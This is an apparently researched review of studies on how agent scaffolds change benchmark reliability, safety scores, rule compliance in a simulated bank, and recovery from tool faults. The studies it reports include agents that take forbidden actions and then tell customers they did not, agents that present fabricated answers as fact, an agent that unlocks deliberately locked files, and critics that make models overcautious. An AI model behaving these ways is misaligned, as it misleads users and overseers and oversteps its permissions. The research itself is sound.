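Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\sigma_M^2 = 1.0$, $\sigma_{TM}^2 = 0.8$ and $\sigma_{MS}^2 = 0.6$. A leaderboard that runs every model on 50 tasks in two scaffolds has these noise terms:

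$$\frac{0.8}{50} + \frac{0.6}{2} + \frac{3.29}{100} = 0.016 + 0.300 + 0.033 = 0.349$$

Its reliability is 1.0 / 1.349, or 0.74. The table shows the effect of changing the number of tasks or scaffolds.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per model | Noise from scaffold fit | Other noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.300 | 0.049 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.005 | 0.77 |
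| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.300 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.120 | 0.073 | 0.84 |

Running ten times as many tasks on the same two scaffolds barely improves the comparison between models, because a model that happens to suit those scaffolds has the same advantage on every new task. Spreading the original 100 attempts over five scaffolds helps more, even though each scaffold then has only 20 tasks.

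A company choosing a complete product has a different question. A good match between model and scaffold is then something it wants to measure, so the scaffold's variance and the interaction both become signal:

$$R_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2 + (\sigma_{TM}^2 + \sigma_{TS}^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n_T}$$

If we add $\sigma_S^2 = 0.6$ and $\sigma_{TS}^2 = 1.0$ to the example, 50 tasks give a reliability of 0.96 for model–scaffold pairs but 0.74 for models alone.

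Hardy and colleagues also measure how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both use the same tasks:

$$R_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n_T}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{TM}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MS}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_T}$$

In the example, the reliability between scaffolds is 0.60. A model's luck in which tasks were chosen counts as signal in this figure because it is the same in both scaffolds.

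### Results for the nine benchmarks

| What the reliability describes | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of model–scaffold pairs | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Ranking of models alone | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Agreement between two scaffolds | 0.151 | 0.852 |

The leaderboard therefore ranks complete agents reliably, but on some benchmarks it is a poor guide to the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

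Online Mind2Web also has the lowest agreement between scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues report that this is likely because Claude models did better in BrowserUse, a browser automation scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

Agreement between scaffolds is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, even though Opus 4.1 went from first to last among four models there. Both results can hold because the benchmark covers 34 models, some of which solve almost nothing in any scaffold. The same models can score poorly in every scaffold while the order of the best ones changes. Hardy and colleagues warn that reliability depends on the models compared and falls when they are close in strength. For a buyer choosing between two leading models, agreement is therefore likely to be below 0.852.

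A risk model needs failure rates as well as rankings, and an agent's failure rate can change a great deal while its rank stays the same. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

They also fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks to estimate roughly how much general scaffold quality varies. Its standard deviation is 0.79 on the log-odds scale, almost the same as the 0.78 for model strength. A scaffold one standard deviation below average would therefore multiply the odds of failure by about 2.2. But the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.06 to 1.74, or a multiplier of 1.06 to 5.7, so the data can't show whether scaffolds or models matter more overall.

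Scaffolds also affected which tasks an agent solved. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the effect of scaffolds varies more from task to task than the effect of models does. In a simpler version of the analysis, tasks explain about 33% of the variance in individual results, models 3.3%, scaffolds 2.0% and the interaction between tasks and scaffolds 5.2%. The scaffold's own share is small, as in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 trial, but two scaffolds with similar overall scores may fail on different tasks.

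Spreading tests over more benchmarks is a cheaper way to improve a general ranking of models. With the same number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. Estimating the effect of scaffolds would still require testing more scaffolds.

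### Missing combinations

Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, too few to estimate how much scaffolds vary in general. For Online Mind2Web, the 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so comparisons across benchmarks depend heavily on the generalist scaffold, which appears on eight. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

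The reanalysis may also miss many of the leaderboard's largest gaps between scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues count 24 models and 26 model–scaffold pairs on SWE-bench Verified Mini, so only two models in their data ran in both scaffolds, while the leaderboard lists both scores for 15 models. Their estimate for this benchmark may therefore rest on little direct evidence about how scaffolds change the ranking.

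They also list a customer service scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had excluded because its prompt contained examples from the test. If the analysis included its results, they could distort the estimates for the customer service benchmark. Removing single models or single combinations of benchmark and scaffold changed the overall variance shares little, but this check could not make up for combinations that nobody had run.

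### A balanced trial on medical tasks

*MedicalHarness* avoids this problem by testing every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw). Each combination attempted all 107 tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in all. The tasks cover clinical calculations, searches through long patient histories, data workflows and hospital web portals. All the scaffolds used the same copy of each model and had the same one-hour limit.

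With a balanced design, the variance in average scores divides exactly into parts due to the model, the scaffold, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. The scaffold and the interaction together account for about a quarter of the variance. Models and repeated runs account for the rest, so models account for more than the scaffold and interaction combined unless differences between runs make up at least half of the total. This counts against extending the claim by Zhang, Xu and colleagues to these tasks, although the five models are small and may not be the comparable frontier models they meant.

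The combined figure doesn't separate the effect that scaffolds have on all models alike from the interaction. No scaffold was best for every model and kind of task, so at least some of the quarter comes from the interaction.

*MedicalHarness* also exposes a weakness in the test that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose for their claim. The test compares the average variance across scaffolds with the average variance across models. The interaction between scaffold and model adds the same amount to both averages, so which is larger depends only on the average effects of each scaffold and each model. A scaffold that helped half the models and harmed the rest equally would not change the result, even if it reversed the model ranking.

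The scaffold's effect on Gemma4-26B depended on the task. When searching patient histories, the model succeeded 49% of the time in ZeroClaw and 77% in Codex, so it failed 2.2 times as often in ZeroClaw. On data workflows, it scored 1% or less in both, so the gap was at most one percentage point.

Scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent answered than in how accurate it was on the questions it answered in every scaffold. Separate tests that changed one feature at a time found that making the agent search for tools, which is meant to save context, could instead use more tokens or lower accuracy. Alibaba's tool search had the opposite effect, but it was tested with hundreds or thousands of tools.

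## Safety and conduct rules under different scaffolds

The trials described so far measured whether an agent finished its task. An agent can also give a biased answer, flatter the user or break a rule while working, and its scaffold could change how often that happens. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the main tests before collecting any data.

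The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks in each of the four conditions, which gave 62,808 responses. The current version of the study analyzes 60,112 of these. It leaves out 2,696, of which 2,000 came from an older Gemini model by mistake.

In the direct condition, the model answered the question in a single call. The ReAct scaffold, a simple loop like the one METR used, gave it up to five rounds of reasoning and tool use. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself, and the model used none of them in about three-quarters of the runs. Those runs ended after one call, much like the direct condition, so the ReAct results are weak evidence about agents with real tools.

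In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first copy can then revise its answer once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

### Average effects and the number needed to harm

| Condition | Safe responses | Change in points | Number needed to harm |
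|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | 14 |

The last column borrows a measure from medicine, where it is the number of patients who have to receive a treatment before one more of them comes to harm. Here it is the number of questions that have to go through a scaffold, on average, to produce one more unsafe response than the direct condition would. It equals one divided by the change in the probability of an unsafe response. For map-reduce,

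$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{|p_{\text{scaffold}} - p_{\text{direct}}|} = \frac{1}{0.073} \approx 13.7$$

which rounds to 14. For every 14 questions, the models gave about 3.4 unsafe responses directly and 4.4 through map-reduce.

The number needed to harm is easy to explain to a manager, but it leaves out the starting rate. In this study, the failure rate rose from 24.1% to 31.4%, which made failures 1.3 times as common and gives a number needed to harm of 14. A rise from 1% to 8.3% would give the same number, but failures would be about eight times as common.

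Before the study, Gringras had set 2 points as the smallest change that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fall within that margin, but the results for single benchmarks are less reassuring:

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | The correct option, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't give the answer | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
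| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | The true option | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | An option that doesn't simply match the user's views | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | Refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only 4 of these 12 changes are reliably within 2 points of zero. The multi-agent average is small largely because a loss on BBQ offsets a gain on TruthfulQA.

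With the critic, accuracy on BBQ fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gives the answer, and rose slightly where it doesn't. This pattern suggests excessive caution, so a lower BBQ score doesn't necessarily mean more bias.

A follow-up experiment supports that reading. It kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing answers. A forceful instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and the models more often replied "unknown" when the answer was in the passage. A mild instruction changed accuracy by less than 4 points. A forceful instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six models. The wording of the review instructions can therefore affect scores more than adding steps does.

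### Answer options that the workers never see

Most of the questions were multiple-choice, which map-reduce handles badly. An invented example in the style of BBQ is "Maria and Robert both phoned the bank. Who had forgotten their PIN? (A) Maria (B) Robert (C) Not enough information". The model might split this into "What do we know about the two callers?" and "Who had forgotten their PIN?" Each worker receives only its own sub-question, so the second worker isn't told that "not enough information" is an option and may pick a name. The final call includes the full question and its options, but it also includes the worker's confident answer, which the model may follow.

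Gringras logged the calls in 150 map-reduce runs to check how often workers saw the answer options. The options were visible in 75 of the 150 questions before the split, but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls.

In a follow-up test, the workers got the options back on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, with five of the models. The models gave 854 safe responses out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 through ordinary map-reduce and 784 through map-reduce with the options restored. That recovers about 60% of the loss, but the share ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to 40% for GPT-5.2 and nothing for Llama 4. These shares are imprecise (the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so the instruction may have helped too.

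Another check gave every worker the full question instead of splitting it. On multiple-choice questions, this version and the direct condition each gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, so sending a question through several calls did no net harm when each call had the whole question. A small test of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, is consistent with this. LangChain's version of map-reduce shows workers the original question, and DeepSeek's score on 50 BBQ questions fell by 4 points with it. On the same questions, the score fell by 28 points with the version that hides the answer options.

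Part of the 7.3-point effect is therefore an artifact of the measurement. Users rarely give an agent a list of possible answers, so a deployed map-reduce system would usually have no list to lose. But it could lose other important information. If a user asks for a week of dinner recipes and mentions a nut allergy, a worker that receives only "suggest a dessert" won't know about the allergy and could suggest something that harms the user. The study didn't test requests like this, so its results don't show how much of the effect would remain in ordinary use.

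The answer format also changes scores, independently of the scaffold. When five models answered the same questions in their own words instead of choosing an option, the share of safe responses rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy and from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ. But a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the free-form ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

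Scoring errors can also exaggerate the differences between scaffolds. In a side test of commercial agent toolkits, the scoring program counted the word "I" in answers such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. One toolkit tended to answer in full sentences and another in single letters, so the bug widened the gap between their scores to 48 points. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

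### Opposite effects on two models

In the sycophancy questions, users describe themselves or their opinions and then ask for the model's view. The average share of non-sycophantic answers barely changed, from 33.8% when models were asked directly to 34.2% in map-reduce. But Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, which narrowed the gap between them from 38 points to less than 3.

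The sub-questions may explain some of this. When Opus 4.6 split a question, it mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in the sub-questions about half the time. When it did, it gave a non-sycophantic answer in 18.7% of cases, compared with 46.0% when it left these details out. Llama 4 mentioned them about a quarter of the time and showed a similar difference. Gringras found this pattern afterwards with an automatic word search, and the questions with and without such details may differ in other ways, so it doesn't prove that mentioning the details caused the sycophantic answers.

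The models also differed when all the benchmarks were combined. Map-reduce doubled Opus 4.6's failure rate, from 14.8% to 30.3%, and slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's, from 10.4% to 9.6% (without the sycophancy questions). The average ratio of 1.3 is a poor estimate of the effect on either model.

Scaffolds nevertheless explain only 0.5% of the variance in individual responses, while benchmarks explain 15.1%. As in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 trial, effects can be large even when the share of variance is small. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA, for example, varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions. The benchmarks' share partly reflects how strict each test is. When asked directly, the models gave safe responses 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% of the time on sycophancy.

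A single overall safety score would hide these differences and may not rank models consistently. Generalizability theory, which Hardy and colleagues used on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, gives such a score a reliability of 0.25 across scaffolds and benchmarks (95% interval 0.00 to 0.88), so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good. The first version of the study reported a reliability of zero. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the author's post about the study, claimed that no overall score could do better, but the data can't support a claim that strong. The revision also cut the effect of answer format on BBQ from 16.2 points to 4.8, while the map-reduce effect stayed at 7.3.

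The benchmarks are only proxies for the harms that matter most, and don't test whether a model would help with a weapon or deceive its operators. Gringras is also the study's only author and built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. When Opus 4.6's results are excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains highly significant, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. An independent replication with different software would be a better check.

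### Banking rules in five scaffolds

The models in that study only answered questions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested agents that could refund fees, transfer money and block cards in a simulated retail bank. A 40-section manual set the rules, many of them based on EU law. The simulation never stopped a forbidden action, so any mistake the agent made took effect.

Four open-weight models each worked through 156 cases in five scaffolds. In the pipeline, the bank's software looks up all the relevant facts first, and the model returns a list of actions with a message to the customer. In the tool loop, the model has the manual in its prompt and calls one tool at a time. The other three are variants of the tool loop. One makes the model search for the relevant sections of the manual, one adds 80 harmless notes about the customer's history, and one has a second copy of the model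 approve or block every action and message.

A case counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden. A program checked this from the log of actions and messages, without a language model as judge.

| Model | Reviewer | Pipeline | Tool loop | Long history | Manual by search | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 93.6% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 82.1% | 11.5 |
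| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92.9% | 88.5% | 84.6% | 85.9% | 89.7% | 8.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.3% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 1.9 |
| All models | 92.1% | 90.5% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 4.8 |

Qwen was the most compliant model with the reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search the manual. Its failure rate was 2.8 times as high with search (17.9% against 6.4%), a difference too large to be chance. The change in rank is less certain because Qwen came first with the reviewer by only one case, though it came last with search by nine.

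For Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changing the scaffold made a larger difference than changing the model did within any one scaffold, where the models were at most 7.7 points apart. The scaffold made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but a significant result for one model and not for another doesn't show that scaffolds affect them differently. A direct test of whether the scaffold's effect varied by model gave p = 0.07, meaning that differences this uneven would arise about 7% of the time if scaffolds affected all four models alike. Huyut calls the evidence that the effect varies suggestive, which seems right. Seven of the 11 groups of rules were so easy that the models rarely failed them except when searching the manual, which left few failures to compare.

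### What the reviewer caught and missed

Compared with the plain tool loop, the reviewer cut violations by a third, from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%. Refusals of permitted requests hardly changed (1.6% and 1.4%), although Huyut had predicted an increase. Adding the reviewer multiplied the number of input tokens by about 1.8. In the earlier study, by contrast, the critic made models too cautious on BBQ. One possible reason for the difference is that the bank's reviewer checked actions against written rules, while the critic had a general instruction to look for problems.

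When the model had to search the manual, it broke rules in 17.1% of cases when the search found no relevant section and 10.3% when it found one. Making the model search the manual creates the same risk as Alibaba's shortlist of tools.

The most common violation came from miscounting days. Customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing, and the agents had to work out whether the deadline had passed. Accuracy on withdrawal cases was between 67% and 71% in every scaffold, and the reviewer didn't improve it, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the agent. A few lines of code in the scaffold could calculate the date reliably. The models ran with reasoning mode off, so turning it on might also help.

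Someone who read only the conversation would miss many violations. In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer it hadn't. In a typical case, the agent cancels a loan after the deadline, but when the customer asks for an exception, it replies that the deadline has passed and it can't cancel the loan.

This happened most often in the pipeline (41% of violations), where the model writes its list of actions before its message. In several cases the model noticed its date error halfway through the message and corrected itself, but the cancellation was already on the list and the scaffold carried it out. The exact percentages are uncertain because two language models identified the denials and the customer's scripted follow-up assumed that the agent had refused. A manual check of 100 cases mostly agreed with the models.

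## Tools that fail or return wrong results

In most of the trials described so far, the agent's tools worked, but in ordinary use a service can time out, be removed in an update or return an outdated value. Some of these faults are loud, meaning the agent receives an error message, and others are quiet, meaning the call seems to succeed but returns a wrong result.

Researchers study how agents respond to tool failures by using fault injection, which means deliberately making a working tool fail at a chosen point in a task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used this method on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for work such as file management, share trading and travel booking. It tested one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model from each of three families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen).

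A fifth of the 1,920 trials had no fault. In the rest, the software that runs the tools was set to inject one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a silently altered value. To alter a value, it changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but left the system behind the tool unchanged. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

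### Noticing, replanning, recovery and repetition

Kraishan measured four responses to faults separately, because a success rate doesn't show whether an agent missed a fault or saw it and couldn't work around it. The study counted an agent as noticing a fault if its next message treated the result as a problem, and as replanning if its next action differed from the one that failed. An agent recovered if it left the simulated system in the same state as a fault-free run, and repeated itself if it called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

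| Fault | Noticed | Recovered | Repeated the same tool | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Altered value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the loud faults, with similar rates for all three, but only 58.8% of the quiet ones. The figure for quiet faults is too high, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the corresponding call had succeeded. If they would have reported problems at that rate anyway, they detected only about 44% of the quiet faults.

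A language model that wasn't told which trials had faults judged whether the agents noticed them. Its judgments matched a human coder's on 86% of 92 trials. It could judge only what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally often. The reasoning models may have noticed some faults in private reasoning that the judge didn't see. Most of the difference came from the Qwen pair, one of three pairs compared, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

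Agents got stuck in a strict loop, repeating exactly the same call three or more times, in less than 2% of trials with a fault. In most of the repetition in the table, they changed the arguments between calls. Kraishan didn't measure repetition in fault-free trials, so some of it may be ordinary work, such as reading several files in turn.

### Why recovery needs a fault-free baseline

Kraishan judged whether an agent had recovered by comparing the system's final state with the state the same model reached on the same task without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault when the model fails a task it can't do anyway. But agents vary from run to run, and two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

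The recovery rate after a timeout was 59.6%, less than 4 points below the 63.3% baseline, and the difference could be chance. The same is true for renamed parameters and altered values. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%.

Kraishan's explanation is that no retry can bring back a missing tool. But Kraishan also writes that later calls behave normally after a fault, so some agents may have given up on a tool that was available again. The comparison is also imperfect because the missing-tool figure covers only trials in which the agent called the tool, while the baseline covers all tasks.

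The 60.4% recovery rate after an altered value may include trials in which the agent gave the user a wrong answer, because the measure detects only wrong actions. For example, if a user asks how much fuel a car has and the agent repeats a wrong number, the trial can still count as recovered because the simulated car is unchanged.

Agents sometimes noticed a fault but didn't recover from it. For a given type of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but the link was indistinguishable from chance once Kraishan also accounted for which model the agent used.

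### Faults that last

Kraishan's agents faced one fault in an otherwise working system. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested much harsher conditions with MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can delay, block or alter results. They ran two open-weight OpenAI models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three scaffolds on 25 tasks. They ran each combination of model, scaffold and task three times with the injector off, three times with it on but inactive, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in all.

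A language model scored completion on a scale of 0 to 10, and the average fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one (p = 0.96), although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate advantage.

The drop is a weaker measure of the agents' tolerance for faults than it seems, because in about nine runs out of ten the injector selected a permanent fault that affected every tool from the first call onwards, so the agent had no working tool to switch to. The scoring also penalized honesty. One agent told the user that its map search was unavailable and scored 0, while another converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3.

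Agents in LangChain lost 0.8 to 0.9 points less than those in the other two scaffolds, but the evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.048 and 0.074, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests tolerance more fairly, because three-quarters of the 400 tasks in its benchmark, ToolMaze, include an alternative tool or route. Where there is no alternative, stopping sensibly counts as recovery. The faults are either loud (the tool reports an error) or quiet (it returns a wrong result without one), and either temporary or permanent. Nine models recovered from 81% of temporary loud faults and 38% of permanent ones, even with a prompt that warned them about failures. They recovered from about 28% of temporary quiet faults and about 18% of permanent ones.

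ToolMaze also supports the MCP-Injector trial's finding about model size. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point higher success rate on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point higher recovery rate. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general rule.

Agents can do much better when the tasks are easy and most faults are temporary. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking the cheapest flight. In a separate test of one fault type at a time, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs in which a service refused requests for arriving too fast, a gap of only four runs out of 80. A simple ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more complex agent that reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Both differences could be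 due to chance.

### Wrong answers built on partial data

After a tool fault, an agent's report to the user can matter more than whether it finishes the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. The researchers injected nine types of fault and compared every final answer with the correct one. Across 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%. They failed honestly in 37.1%, for example by reporting that the data was unavailable, and presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%.

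Many of these last answers were not invented, although the paper calls them fabrications. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the actual total was $48,750.

Agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated data, but in 15.3% of runs where the system denied access to a file. When access was denied, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure. The true fabrication rate for truncated data is probably higher than 38.3%, because in over a quarter of those runs the tool's result contained nothing the fault injector could remove or distort.

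Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects how an agent fails more than the choice of model does. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. However, this conclusion depends heavily on one fault, truncated data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, which is narrower than the range across models, from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

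One controlled experiment kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The difference was small for Llama-3.1-8B, but the other models fabricated answers much more often with partial data.

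Agents rarely questioned truncated or malformed results. In 91% of the runs with such results, they repeated the affected call at most once. Repeating it wouldn't have fixed the result in this experiment, because the tool returned the same kind of damaged data each time.

### One wrong exchange rate in a travel booking

An invented example shows how a wrong result that raises no error message can affect an agent's later steps. A user asks an agent to arrange a trip from London to Tokyo for at most £1,800. The flight costs £750, which leaves £1,050. The agent finds a hotel for 234,000 yen and asks a currency tool for the exchange rate. The tool returns 260 yen to the pound, but the correct rate is 200. This 30% error is within the range that Kraishan used.

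The hotel costs £1,170 at the correct rate, so the agent should look for a cheaper one, but at the wrong rate it appears to cost £900. The agent makes a non-refundable booking, calculates that £150 remains and spends £140 of that on a guided tour. It then tells the user that the trip cost £1,790, just under the limit, when it actually cost £2,060.

No tool returned an error, so an operator who watched only the error log would see nothing wrong. Every step after the first was reasonable given the rate, and the agent would pass a test that checked only for a confirmed flight, hotel and tour.

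Whether the agent could have caught the mistake depends on what its later calls returned. If the hotel's booking page also showed the price in pounds, the agent could have compared the two figures before paying. If only the card receipt showed £1,170, the agent received the evidence after booking. If every document was in yen, it never received any. *SSCBench* (2026) warns that two runs with the same injected fault and the same outcome can differ in whether and when the agent received evidence of the fault. A missed fault therefore doesn't always mean that the agent ignored available evidence.

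### Retries, checks and warnings

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a tool that replays the same fault with and without a proposed remedy. Its suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types, and the five agents tested passed between 77 and 105 of them. All five did worst when a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. For example, when asked for India's current population, three agents gave the 2011 census figure as current, although the tool's result included the year.

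The researchers tried remedies on the weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows two of those results alongside tests of other remedies.

| Remedy | Source | Loud faults | Quiet faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | Mazumder and Lia | Timeouts: passes rose from 3 to 10 out of 10 | Stale data: passes went from 4 to 3 out of 10 |
| Monitor with checks in code | Kaynar and colleagues | No separate average (fabrication over all faults fell from 17.3% to 10.8%) | Truncated data: fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1% |
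| Instruction not to fabricate | Kaynar and colleagues | Denied access: fabrication fell from 15% to 6% | Truncated data: fabrication went from 38% to 40% |
| Instruction to check each result | Kraishan | No clear change | Altered value: noticing went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Warning with recovery strategies | Zhu and colleagues, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Temporary faults: success rose from 49% to 76% | Temporary faults: success rose from 6% to 28% |

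Retries help with timeouts, but a scaffold needs an error message or other signal to trigger them. The wrong exchange rate would produce no such signal, and a second call might return the same cached number. AgentCheck also makes retries look more effective than they are, because it alters only one response and a second call gets the real result. In its tests, retries even fixed permission errors, which would normally persist until someone changed the permissions.

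A retry can also do harm, because the first call may have taken effect before its reply was lost. If the confirmation of the Tokyo hotel never arrives, a second attempt could book another room. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed saved model outputs through software that crashed or delivered the same request twice. In three simple setups, the action took effect more than once in 117 of 200 cases.

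A fuller setup had no repeats in 200 trials. It kept a durable record of each action and gave the action a unique key so that the receiving system could recognize a repeat. After a crash, it also checked with that system whether the action had happened. Without this check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The full setup was also slower, handling only about a seventh as many actions in the same time as the simplest one. It requires the receiving system to support the keys, which an outside service may not do.

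Validating results means checking them in code before the agent relies on them. The monitor in the Kaynar study ran similar checks at the end of a task. Its code checked whether the figures in the answer appeared in a tool's output and recalculated sums and averages, while a stronger model looked for other mistakes. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. But the code checks can't detect that half the rows are missing if the total is correct for the rest. With these checks alone, the fabrication rate for truncated data was 40.7%, no better than without a monitor.

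A better check needs information from outside the faulty result. A scaffold could compare the number of rows received with a separate count, reject a census figure that is too old, or flag an exchange rate that has moved 30% since yesterday. It could also cross-check the rate with a second provider. Mazumder and Lia suggest date limits for stale data and comparisons between calls for contradictory data, but they didn't test either. Cross-checking is the most plausible remedy for the Tokyo booking, though these experiments don't show how well it works. Two providers that copy the same source could share an error.

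Warnings in the prompt have mixed results. Kraishan added a line asking two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was as expected, but it made no clear difference. The ToolMaze prompt, which included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering, worked better. This is possibly because it was more specific, or because some of the wrong values in ToolMaze were easier to spot, such as a negative stock count.

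The benefit also depended on the model. On temporary quiet faults, the warning raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%, but the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 9%.

Letting the model reason in writing before each action seems to reduce fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with an increase in every model. This is compatible with Kraishan's result for reasoning models, because removing a model's written reasoning is a different change from replacing the model with a reasoning model.

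Developers can also train a model to recover from failed tool calls. *PALADIN* (2025) used training examples that paired failed calls with successful repairs. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. The injected faults were execution errors, so this is little evidence of how well models recover when a tool returns wrong output without an error.

Some recoveries are undesirable. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this block on tasks with a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They counted unlocking the file as a repair, but a company might have locked it for a reason.

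### How often tools fail

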